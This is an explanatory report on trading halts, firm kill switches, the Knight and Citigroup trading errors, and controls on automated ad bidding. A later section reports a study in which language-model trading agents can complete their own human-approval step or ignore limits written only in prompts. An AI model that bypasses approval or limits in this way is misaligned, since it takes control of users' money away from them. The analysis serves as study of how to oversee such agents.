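The data fit the model fairly well. *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Vereckey's article for MIT's business school, describes how Chen and colleagues used individual trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 to measure what changed as the market neared a circuit breaker threshold. Volatility rose, and rose faster the closer the market got. Trading volume also rose, and returns became more negatively skewed, meaning that large moves were increasingly likely to be downward.

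This evidence for the magnet effect is weaker than it looks. Volatility usually increases when prices fall, whether or not a threshold is nearby. The sample also contains very few days when the market came close to a halt. According to the working group, the S&P 500 had fallen by 6 percent or more on only five days since exchanges introduced price bands for single shares in 2013, and all five were between March 9 and March 18, 2020. The observations nearest to the first threshold must therefore come almost entirely from the worst days of the pandemic crash.

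Chen said in Vereckey's article that regulators should set the threshold according to how much a market normally moves, because a tight threshold in a volatile market will stop ordinary trading after fairly modest news. Chen added that they should also look for direct evidence of disorderly trading instead of relying on price alone.

A halt triggered by volatility would be one way to follow the second suggestion. A 7 percent slide over a day would leave the market open, while a 4 percent drop in two minutes might close it. But volatility doesn't show whether a market has broken down or is absorbing important news. Traders could also estimate how close volatility was to the limit, so the magnet effect might occur there instead. If fear of a halt raises volatility, as in the model, that fear could even trigger the halt. The gap between the best buying and selling prices, or the number of shares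 available at those prices, might be a better sign that buyers have disappeared. Vereckey quotes Chen as saying that a full policy analysis still needs quite a bit more work.

### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, after a turbulent 2015. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies, fell 5 percent from the previous close, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7 percent.

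The index reached both thresholds on January 4, the first day of trading under the rule. After the 15-minute halt, it fell from the first threshold to the second in seven minutes. It reached both again on January 7, when the whole session lasted half an hour, including the halt. The regulator suspended the rule that day.

The thresholds were only two percentage points apart, and reaching the second one prevented investors from trading until the next morning. An investor who came back after the first halt therefore had good reason to sell at once. A closure for the rest of the day resembles the model much more closely than a 15-minute halt does.

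The first US halt, on October 27, 1997, followed a similar course. According to the working group, trading stopped at 2:36 p.m., with the Dow Jones index down 350 points, or 4.5 percent, and resumed at 3:06. By 3:30 the Dow had lost another 200 points and reached the second threshold, which closed the market for the day. Many people in the industry concluded that the thresholds were too low and too close together, and that the prospect of an early close may have added to the selling. SEC staff pointed out that the Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945.

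Neither case proves that the rule caused the second fall, because investors had real reasons to sell. But together they are fairly strong evidence against setting the threshold for a full closure just below the one for a short halt. The current US thresholds are further apart, and the second halt is as short as the first.

### The United States in March 2020

The four halts of March 2020 gave a better test of the current design. They were all Level 1 halts. The working group, made up of exchange representatives with advisers from large trading and investment firms, studied them at the SEC's request and gives these figures:

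| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The halt mechanism mostly worked. The exchanges promptly halted more than 9,000 shares and funds each time, but options exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 trades that came through after the halts had begun. CME didn't subscribe to the data feeds that carried the halt message, so its staff waited on a conference call for NYSE to announce the halt and then stopped futures trading by hand. This took about a minute each time, and traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in the meantime.

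The working group concluded that the halts seemed to have calmed the market without doing harm. One worry had been that buyers would stay away afterwards. For the three morning halts, the group found that the combined volume of the opening and reopening auctions was, on average, about the same as in an ordinary opening in January 2020. Every share in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Individual shares that then hit their price bands and paused were usually rising.

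The group measured volatility by how much the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices moved from one second to the next. Volatility was unusually high on the four days but dropped quickly once trading resumed. The group concluded that it fell to a level similar to that of January 2020, but in the detailed analysis only exchange-traded funds came close to that level. Shares settled at about the level of the other turbulent days between late February and the beginning of May. The halts may have helped to end an extreme burst of volatility, but they didn't bring back a normal market. Such bursts also tend to fade by themselves, and the group had no comparable crash without a halt to measure against.

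The group's case against the magnet effect rests on where the market stopped falling. On March 11 the index fell as much as 6.07 percent and then recovered without reaching the 7 percent threshold. On March 16 it fell more than 12 percent but didn't reach the next threshold at 13 percent. On the other three days it kept falling after the halt and reached its low between the two thresholds. The group reasoned that if thresholds attracted prices, the lows should have been closer to them. In 2016, an SEC advisory subcommittee had suggested raising the first threshold back to 10 percent, partly because of China's experience. The one person who served on both the subcommittee and the group no longer saw a need for this after March 2020.

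That reasoning can rule out a magnet effect strong enough to pull the market all the way to any threshold it came near, but it provides little evidence about a weaker one that only speeds up the last part of a fall. Three of the four halts began within six minutes of the opening, after heavy selling overnight, so there was little trading before them to study, and on March 16 there was only one second of it.

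March 18 was the only day when the market approached the threshold gradually. It began to fall at around 10:45 and took more than two hours to get there. In the last minutes before the halt, the number of shares on offer at the best prices was close to January levels for most types of security, so buyers had not left. This counts against a magnet effect, but it also suggests that the market could have carried on without a halt. Speaking about March 2020 as a whole, Chen told Vereckey that he saw no obvious signs of dysfunction as the index approached the threshold, and thought that trading would probably have been fine without the halts. However, prices were noticeably more volatile than usual in the five minutes before the March 18 halt, as the model would predict.

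The World Federation of Exchanges, which represents the institutions that run circuit breakers, also found no magnet effect. Exchange representatives sat on the working group too, so neither body is disinterested. But the disagreement with Chen and colleagues could have arisen without bias, because the working group looked mainly at trading after the halts and at where prices ended up, while Chen and colleagues looked at trading as prices fell. A circuit breaker could make prices fall faster before a halt and still leave the market calmer half an hour later.

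### Pauses that spread from one share to another

Pauses in single shares can also disrupt the pricing of exchange-traded funds, as happened on August 24, 2015, when the US price bands triggered more than a thousand pauses. A fund's price normally stays close to the value of the shares it holds, because trading firms buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. If some of those shares are paused, the firms can't be sure what the fund is worth and can't trade the shares to protect themselves, so they quote worse prices for the fund or stop quoting. The fund's price may then fall far below the value of its holdings and hit its own band, which pauses trading in the fund too.

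Each pause was reasonable for the individual share, but so many at once left traders without the information they needed to price everything else. A market-wide halt avoids this by stopping all shares together, but the same problem occurs at the reopening, when some shares start trading before others.

How an exchange reopens a security after a halt seems to affect whether trading soon pauses again. In March 2020, NYSE Arca and Cboe already used price collars with extensions in their reopening auctions, but Nasdaq didn't. The working group found that funds reopened with these collars were less likely to hit their price bands and pause again within the next half hour. The funds on each exchange may have differed in other ways, but the result supports giving an auction more time when buyers and sellers are still far apart on price.

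### Korea in 2026

South Korea had far more interventions in 2026 than in any earlier year, mostly sidecars, which suspend program trading for five minutes. In *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?*, Im (2026) counted 49 on the main Kospi market by September 23, nearly twice the total for 2008, the year of the financial crisis. Sidecars on the Kospi stopped between August 20 and October 13, then resumed. The latest totals come from *Kospi Plunges 5% on "Black Friday"*, a report in the newspaper Segye Ilbo on the market's fall of December 4.

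| Sidecars | All of 2008 | 2026 to September 23 | 2026 to December 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kospi | 26 | 49 | 64 |
| Kosdaq | 19 | 32 | 42 |
| Total | 45 | 81 | 106 |

The market-wide circuit breaker also tripped often. Sources disagree about whether the halt on November 6 was the Kospi's tenth or eleventh of the year. Yonhap called it the tenth in an English report carried by The Korea Times, *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026), but the eleventh of the year and the seventeenth ever in a Korean report carried by Segye Ilbo. Korea JoongAng Daily also counted eleven, which is more likely to be right. If so, nearly two-thirds of all the Kospi's market-wide halts took place that year.

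Critics say that the sidecar no longer works because its five-minute pause is too short to change the course of a market in which algorithms move large sums very quickly. In July, Segye Ilbo's *Do Sidecars Really Work?* listed days on which the market kept falling after one. On July 13 a sidecar blocked program selling when the Kospi was down about 4 percent, but the index fell further until the circuit breaker stopped all trading. The Kospi dropped 6.4 percent on July 16 and 5.7 percent on July 24 despite sidecars on both days.

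Others object to which trades the sidecar blocks. Segye Ilbo's *Market Safety Net in Doubt after Record Activations* cites earlier research by the Korea Capital Market Institute that separated arbitrage, which exploits price gaps between futures and shares, from other program trading, such as trades that reduce a fund's risk. The institute found that these other trades tend to reduce volatility during the day. It proposed exempting them, or suspending programs only when they trade in the same direction as the market and so add to its movement. Im adds that the rule does not distinguish a real threat to the market from a brief gap between futures and share prices, or from the effect of one large program trade.

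A pause in trading works only if people use the time to reconsider, and they may stop paying attention if pauses are too frequent. Seo (2026) warned in *Time to Restore Trust in the "Alarm Bell"* that investors may come to hear a signal that goes off almost every other trading day as background noise.

Defenders point out that individuals do much of the trading in Korea, and that brokers' forced sales of shares bought with borrowed money can deepen a fall. Ko Tae-bong, head of research at iM Securities, told Segye Ilbo that abolishing the safeguards because of one unusual year could make a future crash worse. Lee Hyo-seob of the Korea Capital Market Institute expected the number of sidecars to drop after a reform of single-stock exchange-traded funds at the end of July. The number dropped for a while, but the Kospi had 15 more sidecars between late September and early December.

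The Korea Exchange has ruled out abolishing the sidecar for now, according to *Triggered 68 Times This Year Alone* (Park, 2026). The exchange says the sidecar is mainly meant to keep shocks in the futures market from spreading to shares. If so, critics are wrong to judge it by days when the index kept falling, because it could block harmful program selling while ordinary investors sold on bad news.

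The number of sidecars doesn't settle whether halts calm markets, because it depends mostly on how volatile the market is. The Kospi had no sidecars or market-wide halts from 2015 to 2019, according to Asia Today's *Circuit Breakers and Sidecars Triggered 45 Times This Year*, although the 5 percent threshold was the same then. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korean market hit by 'Black Friday' as Kospi plunges below 5,000* (2026) reports that the index more than doubled between the end of 2025 and June 22, 2026, and that by November 6 it had fallen to 54 percent of its peak.

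Such a count is very sensitive to volatility. If daily moves follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 percent, the market moves 5 percent or more, up or down, roughly once in five years. If the standard deviation doubles to 3 percent, this happens about 23 times a year. Real markets have more extreme days than a bell curve predicts, but doubling volatility can still raise the number of interventions a hundredfold, even if the interventions do neither good nor harm.

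A magnet effect would also raise the count, so a high number fits either explanation. Of the 49 Kospi sidecars up to late August, 24 came when prices were rising and 25 when they were falling, according to Edaily's *A Market Where Sidecars Are Routine* (2026). In the 2017 version of Chen's model, a threshold below the price attracts it and one above the price repels it, so a strong magnet effect should have produced more sidecars on falls than on rises. The near-even split suggests that general volatility was the main cause. This is weak evidence, though, because the model deals with closing the whole market, while a sidecar only blocks program trading for five minutes.

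The outcome of a single halt is just as hard to interpret. When trading stopped at 9:03 a.m. on November 6, the Kospi was at 4,924.61. At 10:15 a.m., about 40 minutes after continuous trading was due to resume, it was at 4,968.55, nearly 1 percent higher. The halt may have given buyers time to arrive, or the selling may already have been nearly over when it began.

A better test would compare days when futures fell slightly more than 5 percent with days when they fell slightly less. If sidecars work as the Korea Exchange intends, falls in futures should spread less to shares on the days when program selling was suspended. This comparison would still miss a magnet effect, because traders can see the threshold approaching on both kinds of day.

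## Order checks and kill switches inside trading firms

A trading halt affects everyone in the market, and it usually comes after prices have moved. A firm that trades by computer can act earlier by checking each order before it goes to an exchange, and it can act more narrowly by cutting off only the faulty program. Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022 had such controls, but each still traded more than a billion dollars of shares by mistake.

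### Checks before an order leaves

Suppose a trader means to sell 10,000 shares at $50 but types 10,000,000. The order management system, the software in which traders enter orders, can check the order against several limits. One limit caps the number of shares, and another caps their total value, here $500 million instead of $500,000. A third compares the order with the stock's average daily volume. If 5 million shares normally trade in a day, this order is twice that. A price limit catches a different mistake, such as offering the shares at $5.

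An exposure limit applies to the combined orders of a desk or firm. It has to count open orders as well as completed trades, because the open ones might all execute before anyone can cancel them. Without such a limit, a faulty program could send thousands of small orders that each pass every check.

An order that exceeds a limit triggers either a *soft block*, which is a warning the trader can dismiss, or a *hard block*, which stops the order whatever the trader does. Firms use soft blocks because unusually large orders are often genuine, and having to ask permission for each one would slow trading. But the person judging the warning is often the one who made the mistake.

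How well a hard block works depends on the rules on who may change it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises Britain's banks and largest investment firms. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) on Citigroup's London trading business, traders changed a maximum-value setting in one system 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the internal approval that the firm's policy required.

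After passing these checks, a large order usually goes to an algorithm that splits it into smaller ones, then to a router that picks an exchange for each. Either program can turn a sensible order into a bad one, so a firm also needs limits at the last point before orders reach the market. Staff are on the loop, watching trading live and receiving alerts. Their strongest control if they see a fault is the kill switch.

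### What a kill switch leaves behind

A kill switch cancels a trading system's open orders and blocks new ones. It may cover one program, one desk or the entire firm. Some orders will execute before the cancellation reaches the exchange, so staff must wait for the exchange's replies to know what the firm now owns. The switch does not reverse completed trades. Cancelling those is a separate and much less certain process that requires the exchange's agreement.

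Using a kill switch may leave a firm with a riskier position than it had before. Suppose a market maker buys $10 million of an exchange-traded fund and sells the underlying shares as a hedge, so that gains on one side offset losses on the other. If someone presses the switch after the firm has bought the whole fund position but sold only $6 million of shares, $4 million remains unhedged, and the program that would normally finish the hedge is off. A 3 percent fall in the market then costs the firm $120,000.

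In May 2018, according to the PRA, a Citigroup desk was to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares at the closing price to move a client's holding from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff saw the rejected purchase, split it in two and got 2 million shares into the closing auction in time, but they didn't see the rejected sale until the auction was over. The one-sided purchase pushed up the closing price. The share price fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. Leaving both orders rejected would have delayed the client's transfer but avoided the exposure.

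For this reason, a firm may want to let some orders through even after a stop. Zhang (2026), in *AllPath*, describes a small automated trading system whose value limits never block an order to close an option position, on the grounds that a control that traps people in a trade can be a hazard. The exception works only if the software has an accurate record of the firm's positions, and a fault may have corrupted that record.

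### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Knight was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its router, SMARS, filled customers' orders by sending out smaller ones. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), the trouble started with Power Peg, a piece of router code that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A counter stopped Power Peg once a customer's order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

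In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders that was due to start on August 1. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. Technicians installed the code in stages from July 27, but one technician failed to install it on one of the router's eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

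At about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, when orders for pre-market trading reached the router, one of Knight's systems began sending staff automatic emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. The emails were the first sign of the fault, and they gave staff almost an hour and a half to find it before it cost Knight any money. But Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them.

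At 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which had no working counter and so kept sending orders after the customer's order was filled. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders had been filled, but this information never reached the router. From 212 customer orders, SMARS produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks over about 45 minutes, or about 1,500 trades a second.

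Senior staff noticed large positions building up as soon as the market opened. The positions appeared in an account for trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped trading when the positions exceeded it. If the unwanted positions grew steadily and all went into this account, they passed the limit in less than a second. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit or raise an alarm, and its figures lagged and became inaccurate when trading was heavy. A price check on outgoing orders didn't help because it didn't cover opening-auction orders received before the market opened.

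The technology team then tried to find the cause while SMARS went on trading. The account held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly trace them. At one point they tried a common remedy for a software fault and undid the latest change, removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This exposed the old Power Peg code on those servers too, so more of the incoming orders with the flag set started the same runaway trading.

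Knight detected the problem quickly once trading began but made the wrong decision about how to respond. Its staff could have disconnected the router without knowing the cause, but they needed a rule for doing so when positions grew without explanation. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide them and no clear guidance on when to take a malfunctioning system off the market. Disconnecting the router would have been disruptive, because SMARS normally accounted for at least 1 percent of trading in US-listed shares. But not knowing the cause was a reason to stop sooner, since nobody could judge whether an attempted repair was safe.

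When the orders stopped, Knight held net purchases of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and net short sales of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. The purchases and short sales were in different companies, so they didn't reliably hedge each other even though the totals were close. Knight's orders had also moved the prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight made up over half the trading. Knight lost more than $460 million on these positions, which pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

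Knight had the means to build an automatic stop. One of its trading groups already had strategies that shut down when they reached a profit-and-loss limit. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when a desk mistakenly used test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but didn't consider whether others could also send mistaken orders.

### Citigroup, May 2, 2022

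Citigroup's failure began on a British bank holiday, when a trader in London wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares as a hedge. The order screen had one field for the value of the basket and another for the number of units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the second by mistake. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the basket, which contained orders in 349 stocks, came to $444 billion.

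The screen field that the trader used to check the total should have shown the mistake. But the data feed behind it was down, and the software used a price of −1 instead of the real one, so the field showed −58,000,000, which looked right. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader didn't check them.

At 8:56 a.m. a single pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, of which 65 were hard blocks and the rest soft. Only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader could choose "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings", and chose the second without reading the whole list. The soft block on the basket's total value was at the bottom, and it showed no figure because of the missing data. A second pop-up then asked for final confirmation and showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

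Clearer warnings would probably have helped, though judging by the second pop-up, a correct number on the screen isn't always enough. A simpler weakness was that the hard blocks applied to each stock separately, at $2 billion or 200 million shares, so they removed the largest orders and let the others continue. The soft block began at $50 million for a single order, and up to $2 billion the main protection at this stage was the trader's attention.

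The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how British financial firms behave, traced the basket through Citigroup's systems. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives these figures:

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Refused by the algorithmic trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
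| Still running when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares in 13 countries by the time the order was cancelled. It had not sold more partly because the trader had chosen an algorithm that spreads an order over the day in proportion to normal trading volume. Even so, within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside Britain fell to just over 4 percent below its previous close.

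A hard block on the whole basket would have prevented all of this. Citigroup had used one at its New York desk since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but had never introduced it in London. Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price had moved too far since the order arrived. Staff had raised the threshold from 5 to 15 percent in the turbulent market of March 2020, and nobody had reviewed it since. The control suspended only eight orders that day.

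People were also supposed to be watching. The team that monitored internal orders was on leave and had handed over to another desk at 8:48, six minutes before the trader entered the basket. In the first six seconds of trading, the monitoring system produced 284 alerts about oversized orders. The covering desk didn't escalate them. Its staff phoned other trading desks and searched the newswires to find out why the market was falling. A third team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

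Trading began at 8:56:40. The Citigroup trader found the error at 9:07 while checking the desk's positions, and cancelled the orders at 9:10:30 after several attempts. Detection therefore took about ten minutes, while diagnosis, decision and action together took three and a half. A faster kill switch would have saved a minute or two at most, but one person reading the alerts could have prevented most of the loss. At Knight, by contrast, staff noticed the positions at once but couldn't explain them.

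Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. The FCA fined it £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, a total of about £61.6 million after each gave a 30 percent discount for settling. The PRA considered the failures worse because it had repeatedly criticised Citigroup's trading controls since 2018. Within two weeks of the mistake, Citigroup put a $4 billion hard block on whole baskets in London, cut the limit on single orders from $2 billion to $250 million and returned the price control to 5 percent.

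### What the law requires

The main American rule is the SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which the agency adopted in November 2010. It applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange, whether they trade for customers or for themselves. As the SEC summarises it, a broker must have controls reasonably designed to:

- keep orders within preset credit or capital limits, added up for each customer and for the firm;
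- stop orders that are wrong in price or size, or that appear to be duplicates.

The broker must also keep a written description of these controls and review how well they work at least once a year. Its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. Knight's case was the first in which the SEC enforced the rule, and Knight paid a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013).

Knight's record gives reason to doubt that the annual review achieves much by itself. Its staff had assessed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. But they mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, five months before the failure. Because of a drafting error that nobody noticed, it stated only that Knight had "processes"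 to comply.

The EU's technical standard on algorithmic trading, Delegated Regulation 2017/589, is usually called RTS 6. It has applied since January 2018, and Britain kept a version of it after leaving the EU. It is more specific about stopping trading than the American rule. A firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on every trading venue it uses, and must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client each order came from. Knight's staff lacked this information about the source of orders when they looked at the mixed account.

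RTS 6 lets the firm choose who operates the kill switch, but compliance staff, who check that the firm follows the rules, must always have direct access to it or be in contact with someone who does. This matters because compliance staff have less reason to keep a program running than a trader or programmer, who may hope to repair a fault and carry on. Relying on a contact can delay the intervention, however, because the compliance officer may have to find a colleague, explain the problem and persuade them to act.

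The standard also requires controls that apply before a kill switch is used. Firms must limit the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages they send. A system must disable itself after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated employee turns it back on. Knight's router needed a similar control. Live monitoring must produce alerts within five seconds of the event. Firms may send an order that their controls have blocked only in exceptional cases. The risk management function must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it, which offers much more protection than a warning the trader can dismiss.

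British law already required effective controls against mistaken orders when Citigroup made its error. The bank's alerts appeared within seconds, so the failure was in how staff responded.

### Trading agents built on language models

Some retail investors now let a large language model trade for them. The model reads news and prices, decides on a trade and sends the order to a broker. In *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, Wang and Saxena (2026) examined the code or documentation of 26 systems that use language models to trade options or advise on them, and recorded which safeguards each system had.

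Seventeen of the 26 systems can execute trades with no mandatory human step. Ten of these have no approval step at all. The other seven have one that is off by default, that a setting can remove, or that the agent can complete by itself. For example, the broker tastytrade requires a trial run before an order, but the agent can request the trial and then use the resulting code to place the order. Three systems require a person to approve every order in every configuration. Of the remaining six, four only give advice, and in two the model can only reject a trade.

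Of the 22 systems that can place orders, only ten enforce a limit before the trade in ordinary code that the model can't change, and only five have enforced monitoring with a kill switch. In other systems, the limit may be a sentence in the model's instructions, which the model can fail to follow. The broker Webull includes limits on order size and value in its software, but the part that checks options orders never uses them.

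Order size is also the wrong measure of risk for some options trades. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell 100 shares at a fixed price, and its seller must buy them at that price if asked. Wang and Saxena give the example of an agent that sells a put at $100 a share, buys another at $95 as protection and receives $1 a share overall. If the stock becomes worthless, the agent loses the $5 a share between the two prices, less the $1 it received, or $400 in total. If it had received the same $1 without buying the protective put, it would lose $99 a share, or $9,900. The agent sells the same number of contracts in both cases, so a limit on that number would allow either trade.

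Human approval may fail in the same way. The customer sees an order that brings in money and may not realise that its protective half is missing. All three systems that always require approval can open positions with no upper limit on losses. Wang and Saxena recommend that brokers calculate the largest possible loss and reject any order that exceeds a cap. Only four of the 22 systems do this before entering a trade.

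The counts do not describe trading systems in general. Nine of the 26 systems are obscure projects that the study included to show a variety of designs. If these are excluded, 13 of the 15 systems that can place orders need no human approval, and four enforce a limit outside the model. The scores are based on each system's public material, so a running system may have more or fewer safeguards. One person did part of the scoring and language models assisted with the rest, and the study did not measure whether a second person would have agreed. The sample leaves out the private systems of professional trading firms, which must also satisfy rules such as 15c3-5 if they have direct access to an exchange.

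### Approval before and after the fact

An automated trader may also change its own rules, and a person can approve those changes beforehand or review them later. Zhang tried both on AllPath, an agent that trades with simulated money at live market prices. Each night the agent reviews the day and proposes changes to its trading strategies. Fixed code checks that each proposal is valid and doesn't give the agent more authority.

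From August 11 to 27, 2026, every such change needed the operator's approval. The operator approved four of the agent's six proposals and rejected two. Both rejected proposals had passed the code's checks and would have bought more shares after a price rise. The operator believed that semiconductor shares move in cycles and preferred to wait for a fall. The median decision took 8.8 hours, and one took more than three days, over a weekend. Such delays are tolerable for a strategy meant to run for months, but they would be too long for stopping a faulty order.

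For the next five weeks, changes from the nightly review took effect without approval. The agent made 56 changes, each within about two minutes of proposing it, and the code rejected none. Nineteen of them were new trading rules. The operator still reviewed the agent's work afterward and removed 11 of these rules, a median of eight days after they took effect.

The 11 removals don't necessarily mean that the agent was wrong 11 times. Four concerned the same rule, which the agent had added to four strategies on one night, and the operator may have removed others while reorganising a strategy. Zhang also notes that the operator is the paper's first author, that no real money was at stake and that the two periods came one after the other in different market conditions. The paper therefore doesn't claim that either arrangement is safer. An automatic safeguard that would have restored human approval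 after a large loss never came into use, so it remains untested.

Neither approval nor the code checks caught the most worrying fault. For several days, all four of the agent's live strategies had the status "draft", so the program watching prices ignored them and their stop-losses, the rules that sell a holding when its price falls too far, were inactive. Every screen still showed the strategies as normal. The operator found the fault by hand and added a permanent "not monitored" label to any strategy with that fault.

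## How ad bidding works and where people can override it

An ad auction ends before a person could read the bid request, so nobody can approve each bid the way a trader's manager approves a large order. Advertisers instead control automated bidding through settings that let them change the target, limit bids or spending, correct the data, or pause the campaign. Some of these controls affect the next bid, while others take days to work.

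### The auction and its deadline

Google runs a marketplace in which other companies' programs bid for space on web pages. According to Google's *Real-time Bidding*, Google sends these programs a *bid request* describing the space for sale, and a program can bid by replying with a price and an ad.

The bidding program has between 80 milliseconds and one second to reply, depending on the ad format and the type of auction, according to Google's *Testing and Releasing Your Application*. Google excludes late replies from the auction. If a program is often late, Google's system automatically sends it fewer requests, adjusting the number over a few minutes. This rule-based override protects the auction rather than the advertiser's money.

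The bidding software can also belong to the ad platform. Google's version, Smart Bidding, uses *auction-time bidding*, which means it sets a new bid for every ad auction. According to Google's *Setting Smarter Search Bids*, Smart Bidding sets millions of bids a second across all campaigns, and more than 80 percent of Google's advertisers were using some form of automated bidding in spring 2021.

### How a target becomes a bid

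Many advertisers give the algorithm a target cost per conversion, often called a target CPA. A *conversion* is whatever the advertiser wants from a click, such as a sale or a sign-up. The basic rule is:

bid per click = predicted conversion rate × target cost per conversion

If the advertiser will pay $50 for a sale and the algorithm predicts that 2 percent of clicks will lead to one, the algorithm bids $1.00 per click. At that price, 50 clicks cost $50 and bring one sale on average.

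*Model Monotonicity in Autobidding Auctions* (Badanidiyuru, 2026) states the rule for each view of an ad and adds a multiplier that the algorithm can adjust. If 5 percent of viewers click and 2 percent of those buy, one view in a thousand leads to a sale. With a target of $50 a sale and a multiplier of 1, the bid is 5 cents a view, or $1.00 a click. When winners pay what they bid and the budget isn't a constraint, the best multiplier is 1. A higher one would push the cost of a sale above the target, and a lower one would lose sales the advertiser was willing to pay for.

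In a second-price auction, the winner pays only what the next-highest bidder offered. *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2025) therefore treats the bid set by the basic rule as the lowest sensible one. If an advertiser with a target of $50 per sale bids $1.00 but pays 80 cents on average, each sale costs $40, so the algorithm can bid more and win more auctions until the average cost per sale reaches $50. Google similarly says that Smart Bidding may raise its bids if recent conversions have cost less than the target.

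Because the target is an average, it doesn't limit any single bid. Suppose a campaign with a target of $50 per sale has made 40 sales at $40 each. It could pay $450 for the next sale and still be on target. Rooijmans warns in *Why Google might be overbidding (and how to stop it)* that extremely high prices for single clicks are not unusual when a campaign is ahead of its target and has money left.

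If a website counts every sale twice, as in the tracking fault mentioned earlier, the algorithm gradually learns a conversion rate of 4 percent instead of 2, and under the same rule the bid rises from $1.00 to $2.00. A real sale may then cost $100, but the reports count it as two sales at $50 each. The campaign appears to be exactly on target, so the algorithm does not lower the bid. If the website stops reporting sales, the predicted conversion rate and the bids fall until the ads hardly appear.

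Faults are often smaller and harder to spot. Rooijmans's *Saving ROAS with Data Exclusions* describes a client whose tracking overstated the value of about 40 percent of conversions by roughly 35 percent for three days. If those sales were otherwise typical, total revenue was overstated by about 14 percent. The client's campaigns had a target for revenue per dollar of advertising, so inflated revenue would raise bids just as extra conversions do.

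### Budgets and pacing

An algorithm that bid on every promising click could spend a day's budget by mid-morning. *Pacing* prevents this by adjusting bids so that the money lasts. Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, describe a simple method for an advertiser who wants the most value after costs:

bid = value of the click ÷ (1 + *a*)

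The number *a* starts at zero. It rises when the campaign pays more per auction than its budget allows on average, and falls when it pays less. If a click is worth $1.00 and *a* has reached 0.25, the bid is 80 cents. When the budget runs out, the bidding stops.

Pacing can hide a fault. If an error doubled the value of every click, a campaign that always spends its full budget would end up with much the same bids as before, because *a* would rise to compensate. But if the error doubled only the value of sales made on phones, money would move from computers to phones while total spending stayed the same, so an alarm on the budget would not go off.

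A daily budget on Google is an average. According to Google's *About spending limits*, most campaigns can cost up to twice their daily budget on any one day and up to 30.4 times that budget in a month (the average number of days in a month). An advertiser with a $10 budget may pay up to $20 in a day but no more than $304 in a month. If Google's system is slow to stop the ads and they get $23 of clicks in a day, Google covers the extra $3. Campaigns billed only for conversions have no daily limit, but the monthly limit still applies.

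The monthly limit also applies in full to campaigns that run only on certain days. Google began introducing this way of pacing scheduled campaigns on March 1, 2026, according to an email quoted in PPC Land's *Google Ads budget pacing with Ad Scheduling*. For a campaign with a $100 daily budget that runs only on weekdays, the system's spending target is now $3,040 a month, or about $138 on each of 22 weekdays. An advertiser who budgeted $2,200 for those 22 days could spend $840 more than planned even when the system works correctly.

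### Controls from weakest to strongest

**Changing the target** changes every bid in the campaign. Google's *Setting Smarter Search Bids* says the algorithm responds immediately, and that a manager who wants bids 20 percent higher can raise the target by 20 percent. In the double-counting example, cutting the target from $50 to $25 would bring the bid back to $1.00. But this works badly if the fault affects only some clicks, because the new target applies to all of them. It also leaves the false data in place. Once someone corrects the data, the bid drops to 50 cents unless the manager restores the $50 target.

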